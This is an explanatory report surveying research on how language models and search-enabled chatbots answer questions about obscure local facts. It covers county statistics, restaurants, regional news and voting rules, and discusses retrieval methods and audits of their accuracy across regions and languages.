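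The researchers then examined the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before answering. They fitted a formula to estimate a statistic from these numbers, using counties in some states, and tested it on counties in the other states. For population and unemployment, the model's written answers ranked counties about as accurately as the formula did, or more accurately. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the formula did much better.

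The formula didn't reproduce exact values, so the hidden states probably contain rough information about each county rather than a memorised mortgage figure. Fitting it also required some true figures, although 50 were enough to beat the written answers for nearly all the statistics. The 2% rule in *LOCALBENCH* gives no credit for such rough information, so a model could correctly identify one county as much poorer than another and still get both incomes wrong.

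Buckmann and colleagues found no consistent overall gain from reasoning when they compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model without reasoning. QwQ-32B did better on the three county statistics where the model without reasoning was weakest. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it started from an uncertain figure for the national rate and guessed that the rate would be somewhat higher in a county with economic problems.

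### Restaurant recommendations in five cities

Most small businesses leave less of a written record than a county does. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each request described a user by age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby, which gave 320 profiles per neighbourhood. The model had to name exactly ten restaurants within 5 kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre. In a second test, the researchers supplied a list of restaurants. They sent nearly a million requests across the two tests.

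On average, 31.1% of the names matched no local venue in a 2024 database of real food venues, and 94.2% of the real venues within 5 kilometres never appeared in a model's answers to any profile.

| Model | Names that matched no real venue | Real venues never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |
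| Average of all five models | 31.1% | 94.2% |

Judging from the averages, the fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, invented about 41% of its names. The rate of invented venues was 11 percentage points lower for the newer OpenAI model than for the older one, and 8 points lower for the newer Google model. None of the five was its maker's strongest model. Larger models might do better, since size helped with obscure facts in Li's test, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any.

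Each different name counts once towards the 31.1% figure, however often a model repeats it, so the figure is not the chance that a given recommendation is false. If a model recommended the same real restaurant to 319 users and an invented one to one other user, half of its names would be invented, but only one of its 320 recommendations would be false.

Some of the restaurants counted as invented may be real, because they opened after 2024 or the database missed them. When Chen and colleagues added 2026 listings from the review site Yelp, the pattern of rates across neighbourhoods barely changed (a correlation of 0.986). This supports their comparisons between neighbourhoods, but the correlation could be this high even if the overall rate were no longer near 31%.

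Models invented more names in neighbourhoods where restaurants had fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. They also invented more where fewer residents had degrees and where population density was lower. In New York, the rate of invented names was lowest in Manhattan and higher in several neighbourhoods of the outer boroughs.

After accounting for the other characteristics, models invented more restaurants in richer neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the country studies might suggest. Chen and colleagues suggest that these areas have more small, specialised restaurants that local people know but few write about. But income and education usually go together, so their separate effects are hard to interpret.

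### Why an unmentioned restaurant may still be known

A model that leaves out a restaurant may still know about it. Each request allowed only ten names, and an area with a 5-kilometre radius can contain far more restaurants than that. If an area had 2,000, a model that named 116 different real ones across all 320 profiles would have left out 94.2%. The number of venues in an area was by far the strongest predictor of the share left out, so this share partly measures how crowded the area is.

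In the second test, Chen and colleagues gave the models the names and addresses of 100 real venues, chosen at random from each area, and told them to pick ten. The models then invented almost no venues. But on average, a model never picked 41.5% of the listed venues for any of the 320 profiles.

Chance can't explain that result. If a model picked ten names at random each time, the probability of missing a particular venue 320 times would be 0.9³²⁰, which is practically zero. A model that always gave the same ten names would leave out 90% of the venues. The tested models varied their choices but consistently avoided certain venues.

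Chen and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge can't fully explain the omissions, because the models were given every venue's name. But the list gave only names and addresses, so the models may still have lacked information about what some venues were like, and might have favoured those described in their training data. The number of Yelp reviews predicted selection about 14 times as strongly as the rating did, which fits this explanation. However, all the measured characteristics together explained only a small part of why the models picked some venues and not others.

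The models also tended to omit the same venues. All five left out the same 18.8% of the venues on the lists, compared with the 2.0% expected if each model's omissions were independent of the others'. Someone who consults a second chatbot may therefore still not hear about restaurants the first one missed.

Models' restaurant recommendations also depend on who asks. The typical bill at restaurants they recommended to the highest income group was more than twice that at restaurants they recommended to the lowest, even though they chose from the same lists. Telling GPT-4o-mini that every user had the same budget didn't remove the difference. A single request therefore reveals little about a model's knowledge of restaurants.

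A better test of knowledge would ask about each place directly. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example about Haidian District in Beijing. The options include Haidian Library, which exists, Silver Spoon Cafe, which the researchers made up, and "None of the other options". A model that chooses the cafe accepts a fabricated place, and one that chooses "none" fails to recognise the library.

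### Web search for restaurants

Chen and colleagues repeated the open request with a version of GPT-6 Luna that could search the web. The share of invented names fell significantly in only two of the five cities. The share of real venues that the model never mentioned rose significantly in three cities and didn't fall in any. The model still mostly did worst in the same neighbourhoods as before.

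The 2024 database may hide some of the benefit of search. Search should be especially useful for finding recently opened restaurants, but the main comparison would count those as invented. If searches keep returning the same lists of popular restaurants, that might help explain the rise in unmentioned venues, but Chen and colleagues didn't examine what the model found.

The test with supplied lists shows that a model can avoid inventing restaurants when it has the names of real ones, but web search may not give it a suitable list. The researchers asked only for recommendations, so the test doesn't show how much search would help a model answer a question about one named restaurant, such as who owns it.

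### Local knowledge outside the United States

*BertaQA* (2024) tested language models on questions about the Basque Country, a region in Spain and France, and about the rest of the world. GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, answered 72.7% of the Basque geography and history questions correctly, compared with 89.3% of the global ones. The gap was wider for film and television, where the model got 63.8% of the Basque questions and 92.6% of the global ones right. Its average gap across eight subjects was about 20 percentage points.

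A newer study, *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025), tests knowledge of individual businesses using records of 1.35 million shops, restaurants, hotels, clinics and other businesses in nine large Chinese cities. The researchers, many of whom work at the Chinese local-services company Meituan, wrote 900 questions that take several steps to answer, for example by finding businesses that meet a set of conditions and fitting visits to them into a schedule.

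The researchers gave three models no tools, then a searchable database of the businesses, and then the database together with web search:

| Model | No tools | Business database | Database and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.3% | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.9% | 23.9% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.8% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

Access to the database roughly tripled the scores. The comparison isn't exact, because He and colleagues checked the answers given without tools against the platform's real records, while the database contained names and addresses altered to protect privacy. Web search, which supplied other information such as weather and local events, added about 9 points on average but also slightly increased the share of claims unsupported by the retrieved evidence.

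Even with both tools, the best model failed on almost two-thirds of the questions, although the researchers had checked that the tools could supply the evidence for every step. Three specialists examined 580 of DeepSeek V3.2's failures and attributed 39% to poor decisions about when to use each tool, 31% to a lack of planning, 19% to irrelevant material in long search results, and 12% to searches that left out important conditions. Allowing DeepSeek up to eight rounds of searching instead of five lowered its score from 35.6% to 32.4%.

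## What retrieval adds for rare facts in controlled tests

When a model with a search tool gives a wrong answer about a county or a restaurant, the score alone doesn't show which of four steps failed. The collection that the system searches has to contain a document that states the fact. The search has to rank that document high enough for the model to receive it. The model then has to find the relevant passage in what it received and use it correctly, for example by naming the current county clerk rather than the previous one.

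Small failure rates at each step of retrieval can combine into a large one. Suppose a suitable document exists for 90% of questions, the search returns it in 80% of those cases, the model picks out the right passage in 90% of those, and it uses the passage correctly in 90% of those. The success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%. If a document existed for only 10% of questions, the same system would succeed on about 6%. After a failed search, a model can sometimes answer from its weights, but seldom for rare facts.

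### Giving the model the right paragraph

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models without a search step, giving them the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the correct answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the models now did better on questions with fewer relevant training documents. The researchers think that questions about rare facts are easier on average for anyone who has the right text.

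They then replaced the chosen passage with the top three paragraphs from BM25, a standard keyword search method. BM25 scores a paragraph by how often it contains the words of the question, and gives more weight to words that few paragraphs contain. With these paragraphs, the models did better than without search at every level of rarity, and they no longer scored poorly on rare facts. However, the search was somewhat less likely to find a paragraph containing the answer when a fact had few relevant documents.

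If these small, old models could read a short, correct paragraph about an obscure subject, current models should have little trouble doing so. But every question had an answer on a known Wikipedia page, so the first step could not fail.

### When a search misleads the model

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. The researchers randomly sampled Wikidata facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and turned them into questions with templates. They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, each alone and with a single Wikipedia paragraph retrieved by either BM25 or Contriever, a search program that compares the meanings of texts.

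On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, answered 19% correctly without search. A GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion weights did better than that when it had Contriever's paragraph. Across all the questions, Contriever raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but this overall gain includes many losses:

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
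|---|---|---|
| Correct with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Correct only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Correct only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Judging roughly from these figures, the search was a much bigger problem than the reading. The paragraph contained the answer for about 42% of the questions, and GPT-3 answered about 84% of those correctly. On the other questions, GPT-3 was right about 10% of the time with the unhelpful paragraph and about 22% without it, so a failed search roughly halved its accuracy.

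On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without search, because many of the answers were already stored in its weights. The researchers therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, in which the system searches only if the subject's page views are below a threshold and otherwise answers from the model's weights. For each type of fact, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write background passages, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

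The rule is useful when questions cover both famous and obscure subjects. For questions about county clerks, it would nearly always lead to a search, so accuracy would depend mainly on how good the search was.

### Searching for rare names

Contriever is an embedding-based search program. It turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. It can match "physician" with "doctor", which a keyword search would miss. But it learns which texts belong together from examples, and few of those examples contain any particular rare name.

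Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, tested this weakness with EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as who a given person is married to. The embedding-based program DPR did significantly worse than BM25. It confused subjects with similar names, and some of the passages it returned didn't mention the subject. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), the top 20 passages contained the answer for 56.6% of the questions with DPR and 70.8% with BM25. Combining DPR with a second embedding model, trained to imitate keyword search, raised the figure to as much as 74.0%.

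Newer retrieval programs have only partly narrowed the gap. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with BM25 and a version of Contriever that they had retrained on rare subjects. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer. "Rare" subjects had a frequency between 10 and 100, and "frequent" ones had a frequency above 10,000.

| Search method | PopQA, rare | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, frequent |
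|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.3% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Retrained Contriever (RPDR) | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

NV-Embed, a newer embedding model, did far better than BM25 on frequent subjects. On rare subjects, it matched BM25 on EntityQuestions but did worse than BM25 on PopQA. BM25 did better on PopQA's rare subjects than on its frequent ones, perhaps because an unusual name appears in only a few passages, while a famous one appears in thousands that don't answer the question.

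Retraining helped Contriever distinguish similar names. When asked for the birthplace of John XIX, an eleventh-century pope, the original version returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a living church leader, while the retrained version found one about the pope. The researchers removed the facts that PopQA tests from their training questions, but they generated those questions from Wikidata with templates, much as PopQA's makers had done, so the gain could be smaller on questions that people word themselves.

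GPT-3.5 answered more questions about PopQA's rare subjects correctly when the search was better: 22.7% without search, 30.5% with BM25 and 41.4% with the retrained search program. On frequent subjects, BM25 lowered its accuracy from 50.3% to 42.6%, so a poor search could harm this later model too.

Zhang and colleagues also read 50 of the retrained program's failures. In 36 of them, the subject had a name with a complex structure or rare characters, such as the Hungarian Ernő Noskó. This might put some countries at a disadvantage, since a name that is unusual in mostly English training text can be ordinary where its owner lives. The researchers suggest keyword search for such names. When they added a program that chose between the two methods for each question, the figure for PopQA's rare subjects rose from 74.5% to 79.1%.

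### Subjects that embedding search misses

Some subjects may be hard for a search program to find whatever the query. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such subjects in a large random sample of Wikidata entries that have English Wikipedia articles. The study used other subjects that Wikidata links to each entry as queries. For example, a query about Romanesque architecture should lead to a St. Martin's Church built in that style. The search program ranked the opening paragraph of the church's article among 800 candidates, and the others were about subjects with no direct link to the query. A place in the top 50 counted as a hit. A subject's score is the share of its queries that produce a hit.

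Random ranking would give an average score of about 6%. Taghavi and colleagues report an average of about 11% for Contriever, but one of their tables implies 23%. The same table implies 50% for ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight programs they tested. Low-scoring subjects had embeddings in recognisable regions, so the researchers could predict a subject's score from its embedding alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78.

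These averages don't show how often a program fails on real questions. Someone looking for the church would probably type its name, and the opening paragraphs about the church and the architectural style might not mention each other's subjects.

The researchers built a system, Argus, that uses their predictions to improve the searchable collection. It finds the names in each document and flags those with a low predicted score. It looks up each flagged name in a set of Wikipedia opening paragraphs, then adds copies of the document with the matching paragraphs attached. Across eight search programs and three benchmarks, this raised nDCG by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 points for the top ten. nDCG measures ranking quality from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

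The extra text helped mainly when it was relevant. On three subjects from one benchmark, attaching paragraphs about the flagged names raised the score of the retrieval model BGE-M3 from 10.4 to 13.9, while attaching random paragraphs raised it only to 10.9. Even 13.9 is low, partly because these benchmarks test searches that require reasoning.

Taghavi and colleagues interpret the results as a long-tail problem in search itself, but they didn't compare the scores with any measure of popularity. A subject could be hard to find because of how its article describes it, even if the subject is well known. Their remedy also needs a Wikipedia paragraph about the subject. If a county clerk has no article, for example, the lookup might return nothing useful or a paragraph about someone else with the same name.

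### Names that several subjects share

Shared names also distort the tests themselves. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8% to 30% of the questions about rare subjects in PopQA and similar benchmarks use a name that isn't unique. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question that asks who created *Finale*, the title of both an album and a song. The answer key accepts only the musician Madeon.

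Xion and colleagues used links between Wikipedia subjects to clarify which subject each question was about. This improved accuracy by up to 24.7%, with significantly larger gains for models with retrieval than for those without it. A search for an ambiguous name can return accurate documents about the wrong subject, which may explain the difference. Retrieving more documents didn't improve the results, but models were highly accurate when they received exactly the right information.

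Some of the failures on rare subjects in earlier studies therefore came from faulty questions. Shared names also cause problems outside the tests when people ask about local figures. A person who asks about a sheriff called John Smith has to say which county, and the search then has to find documents that mention both the name and the county.

### News claims from six regions

Retrieval could narrow the gap in accuracy between regions if the documents covered all of them equally well. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* tested this with 600 news statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. Three models labeled each statement true, false or unclear. They did this with the statement alone, as an agent that could look up Wikipedia articles, and with the news article or fact-check that settled the matter. "Unclear" counted as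 wrong, and the Global North again included Asia-Pacific.

| Model | Condition | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Statement alone | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia agent | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | Correct article | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Statement alone | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia agent | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29.0 |
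| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct article | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Statement alone | 89.0% | 75.3% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wikipedia agent | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct article | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4 |

When given the correct article, the models handled statements about Africa almost as well as those about North America. This was an easy test of reading, though, because the article for a false statement was a fact-check of that same claim by the news agency AFP.

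With access to Wikipedia, the gap stayed about the same for GPT-4o, grew slightly for Llama and doubled for Claude. Accuracy on African statements fell from 43% to 19% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 24% for Claude.

Most of these losses came from the models labelling more statements "unclear". With Wikipedia, GPT-4o gave that label to 396 statements, up from 184, and Claude gave it to 285, up from 49. When the models chose true or false, they were about as accurate as before. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% without it, and Claude was right 92% of the time in both conditions. Claude got 87 more statements right for the North than for the South but gave only 24 wrong true-or-false answers in total, so its wider gap must come mainly from "unclear" labels. Answering "unclear" is sensible when an agent finds no evidence, but it leaves the user without an answer, and this happened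 more often with statements from the Global South.

Wikipedia was a poor source for many of these claims because a general encyclopedia isn't meant to cover every rumour. One claim was about quotations in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticised rich Africans. The agent could look up articles only by subject, so GPT-4o opened the article on Putin, requested two sections that didn't exist and then read the one on his public image.

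By contrast, web search nearly closed the gap between rich and poor countries in Moayeri and colleagues' test, which used statistics published for almost every country. Together, the two studies suggest that retrieval narrows regional gaps when the available documents cover the regions evenly, but can leave those gaps unchanged or widen them when coverage is uneven.

### What persistent search agents can reach

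The Wikipedia agent could make up to 15 lookups but couldn't search the wider web. Newer search agents can rephrase a failed search, follow links and compare pages, which mainly improves the second step. In the example at the start of this section, if a second search had an 80% chance of finding a document that the first one missed, the two searches together would find 96% of the documents that exist, and overall success would rise from 58% to 70%. Even a perfect search would raise it only to 73%, because 10% of the questions have no document to find. In practice, the gain from a second search is likely to be smaller, since a problem that made the first one fail, such as an ambiguous name, may also affect the second.

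BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests this kind of persistence. People write each question by starting from a subject they already know about and describing it through several obscure details, so the answer is hard to find but easy to check. To do well, an agent has to combine clues, abandon unpromising leads and recognise the one subject that fits every detail.

These skills would help an agent find a county clerk's name in meeting minutes posted online. But the question writers could document every answer, so the first step succeeds by design. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how an agent performs when the only record is on paper or when nobody has written the fact down.

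The clues in a BrowseComp question also help an agent judge whether it has found the answer. A question about which deputy in a clerk's office actually sets priorities has no such clues, so the agent may find the official list of duties and give a plausible answer that everyone in the office knows is wrong.

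## How deployed search chatbots perform across regions and in local elections

The retrieval experiments used search programs and document collections that researchers could inspect and change. A commercial chatbot that answers questions about a local election is a finished product that combines a model with a search service, a ranking method and the company's own instructions. Auditors test this whole system by asking it questions and checking the answers. An audit can reveal failures that a test on a fixed collection can't, such as those that occur when a publisher blocks the product from reading a page.

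Audits reveal much less about causes, because companies disclose little about how their products search. Licensing is one hidden factor. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers to questions drawn from BBC stories, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened AI companies with legal action, so a low rate may reflect compliance with these limits rather than poor search.

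Companies also change their products without notice. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that in February 2026, Google's AI search suddenly stopped writing summaries for election questions in private browsing mode and returned only links. The change came between two rounds of a study by the nonprofit States United Democracy Center.

Most of these audits also use an API, a connection for software developers, which may lack some of the consumer product's safeguards. Anthropic raised this objection to an October 2026 election audit, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The auditors replied that they had compared Claude's API and website and found similar answers.

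### Same-day news from six BBC services

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from that day's stories on each of six regional BBC services, 2,100 in total. The questions were in the language of the service and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Each had five possible answers.

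| Chatbot | US & Canada | Hindi | All six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 69.0% |

Four chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about events that happened after their training ended. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions in April, the strongest chatbots' scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, and the average drop was 16 to 17 points.

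Accuracy averaged 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. Every chatbot did worst on Hindi. This is partly because BBC Hindi publishes more stories about local events, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every region. But even among education questions, accuracy was lower in Hindi than elsewhere.

A test with web search switched off suggests that search causes much of the gap. Without it, GPT-5 scored about the same on the US and Canadian questions (roughly 58%) as on the Hindi ones (roughly 60%). Search added about 31 points on the US and Canadian questions but only 15 on the Hindi ones.

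### Where the errors arose

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same subject that gave different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3.3%. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so these shares are approximate, but they indicate that most errors came from failing to find the right document rather than from misreading it.

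When the chatbots found nothing relevant, the question was usually about a very local detail. Many of the Hindi errors concerned incidents in villages, local administration, or statements by people the English-language press seldom covers. Every question was based on a BBC article, so a suitable document always existed, although some of the chatbots may not have been allowed to access it.

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that chatbots often answer Hindi questions from English sources. In one case, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English page that gave 10% to 12%. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

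That can't be the whole explanation, because English Wikipedia supplied only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions and was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was about 90%. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely than they would be for a user in India.

Some of the answers counted as errors also reflect disagreements between sources, because the test took its correct answers from BBC articles. When asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose five million. The test marked this wrong because the BBC had reported about six million.

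### Questions with a false premise

For four days, Suzgun and colleagues also altered one detail in questions from the US and Canadian service. For example, one BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked about the six survivors. One of the options repeated the description of the dead. A sixth option let the chatbot answer that it had too little information.

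| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. Chatbots that noticed the mistake in a question sometimes still answered incorrectly, and Grok 4 often answered correctly without pointing the mistake out. The test covers only 100 questions per chatbot, all in English and all designed to mislead, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer. But people do make such mistakes, for example by asking about a county clerk who left office last year as if she were still there.

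### News sources in Latin America

If chatbots miss local reporting, that should be visible in the sources they use. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the news outlets returned by four language models with those returned by Google, Bing and Yahoo. They wrote questions about 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine countries, and varied the question's language and the user's location. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar, all since superseded.

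The first measure is the share of outlets from the country where the event took place. The second is the effective number of outlets,

*N* = 1 / *C*,

where *C* is the probability that an outlet picked at random from one answer is the same as one picked at random from another. If two such picks match once in 25 tries, *N* is 25, the same as if the system drew evenly from 25 outlets. A low number means that the same few outlets keep appearing.

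These results are for local users, who searched from within the country in its main language. The effective number is for questions about a single country.

| System | Domestic share compared with search engines | Effective number of outlets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 points | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 points | 29.2 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 points | 42.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 points | 18.4 |
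| Google | – | 24.3 |
| Yahoo | – | 44.9 |
| Bing | – | 53.6 |

For these users, only 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic, and all four models returned a smaller share. The results were mixed for tourists, emigrants and foreigners. For tourists, for example, GPT-4o mini's domestic share was 5.9 points higher than the search engines' share, while Grok 3's was 7.6 points lower.

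The evidence on variety is also mixed for local users, since Grok 3 drew on a wider range of outlets than Google, but it is much clearer for questions in English. For a user in the United States asking in English about one country, the search engines' effective numbers were between 80 and 87, compared with 12 to 45 for the models.

Kerche and colleagues measured sources but did not grade the answers, so the study can't show whether using fewer domestic outlets made the models less accurate. Foreign sources are sometimes the obvious choice. One event listed under Venezuela was a judge's ruling on deportations from Texas, which American reporters were well placed to cover. A shortage of Peruvian sources would be more worrying for a dispute within a Peruvian town.

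The supply of local sources also limits what any search can return. Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher share of domestic sources, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged more than 50% across all the systems.

### Voting rules in ten American states

Elections test local knowledge more directly, because rules differ between states and often between counties, and officials publish the correct answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six chatbots with web search in June 2026. Each chatbot answered 20 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 were ordinary voter questions and five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims.

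Seven analysts graded the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources. Of the 900 English answers, 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, meaning the main point was correct but a voter who relied on the answer could miss a required step. About 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

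The table shows the share of answers that were accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet are calculated from the reported declines.

| Chatbot | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| Average | 71% | 55% |

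Differences between states are much less certain. Each chatbot answered only 15 ordinary questions per state in English, so one answer changes its score for that state by almost seven points. The researchers asked each question once, although a chatbot's answers can vary, and they advise treating these differences as indicative. They also chose states partly because rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so 29% is not an estimate for the whole country.

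Seven of the 15 questions were the same in every state, and the other eight were about each state's own laws and procedures. They are a good test of whether a chatbot can find current public rules, but only indirect evidence about whether it can find out who runs a particular county's election office.

### Why election audits give such different error rates

Other audits report error rates from zero to almost 40%. In October 2026, NPR reported that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had found 13.9% of answers about voting procedures to be outdated or inaccurate. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about one in ten of ChatGPT's. The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Counting every response that contains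 an error can give a much higher rate than checking only the answer to the voter's question, because a long response has more chances to include a mistake.

CyberScoop reports that States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in 2025, and none from either in 2026. The second round covered three states instead of six. Google's switch to links may also explain part of its improvement, since a list of links contains few factual claims.

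Accuracy seems to have improved since 2024, when AI Democracy Projects (2024) had experts rate 130 answers from five models. A majority of the experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. But the audits used different questions and grading rules, so they can't show how large the improvement is.

### Agreement and conflict with laboratory tests

The BBC audit supports the laboratory finding that models can usually read the right document once they have it. Its regional pattern also differs from that of the tests without search, where models generally did worst on poorer regions. Accuracy was 88.9% for BBC Afrique, the French-language service for Africa, close to the 91.3% for the United States and Canada. It was much lower for Hindi, although India has a far larger economy than any French-speaking African country. Search may have made up for much of what the models didn't know about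 Africa, as it did for the World Bank's statistics, but the BBC's main stories are unusually easy to find.

The audits appear to conflict on language. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish scores were within about 2.4 points of English in the BBC audit, while Spanish was 16 points below English in ISD's. Multiple-choice tests may miss part of the gap because they can't detect incomplete answers, which accounted for about ten of ISD's 16 points. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options, GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points, though on only 25 questions.

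ISD's audit and the BBC test also seem to conflict on false claims. Each chatbot in ISD's audit endorsed the misleading claims in the English questions at most 4% of the time, while GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises in the BBC test. The two studies used different models and different kinds of claims. ISD used recurring allegations, such as claims about voting by noncitizens, which officials and journalists have often rebutted. Suzgun and colleagues changed small details of that day's news, creating false claims that nobody had yet had a reason to correct. A mistaken belief about a local official is more like the claims in the BBC test.

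In the election audits, chatbots again had trouble with long-tail names. When Forum AI asked why voters should elect Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, Claude confused him with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent. A States United study found no factual errors in ChatGPT's 2026 answers, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primary elections for governor 88.9% of the time. Thania Sanchez, who leads the group's research, says that chatbots may name the Republican and the Democrat in a race but leave out third-party candidates, who usually receive the least coverage.

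## Where local information lies beyond search and browsing agents

Retrieval tests mostly use facts published online, but much of what people know about a small place is harder to reach.

### From open pages to unwritten knowledge

The easiest sources to find are pages in a search engine's index, its stored record of web pages. For a small town, these may include the council's home page, the local by-laws and some newspaper articles. But not all public pages are indexed, and Gao and colleagues say that search engines poorly index many of the forum threads and small news outlets behind their county benchmark. Neophytou and Mitra (2026) argue in *Open, to What End?* that the dominant search engines neglect local communities and less widely used languages. They make the case for publicly governed search but don't measure this neglect.

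Other public records appear online only after someone fills in a form. A county's property site may show a house's owner only after a visitor enters the address, and a court's site may show a case only after a visitor enters a name or case number. No link leads to these records, so a program that finds pages by following links will miss them.

Some local information is available only to people who pay, log in or belong to a group. The US federal courts charge by the page for most documents in PACER, their online records system, and HM Land Registry charges for a copy of the entry for a property in England or Wales. Administrators of a private Facebook group decide who can read it. In Brazil, India, South Africa and many other countries, people share local news in WhatsApp groups, which search engines can't read. A survey can show how many people get news this way, but not how much of that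 news is missing from the open web.

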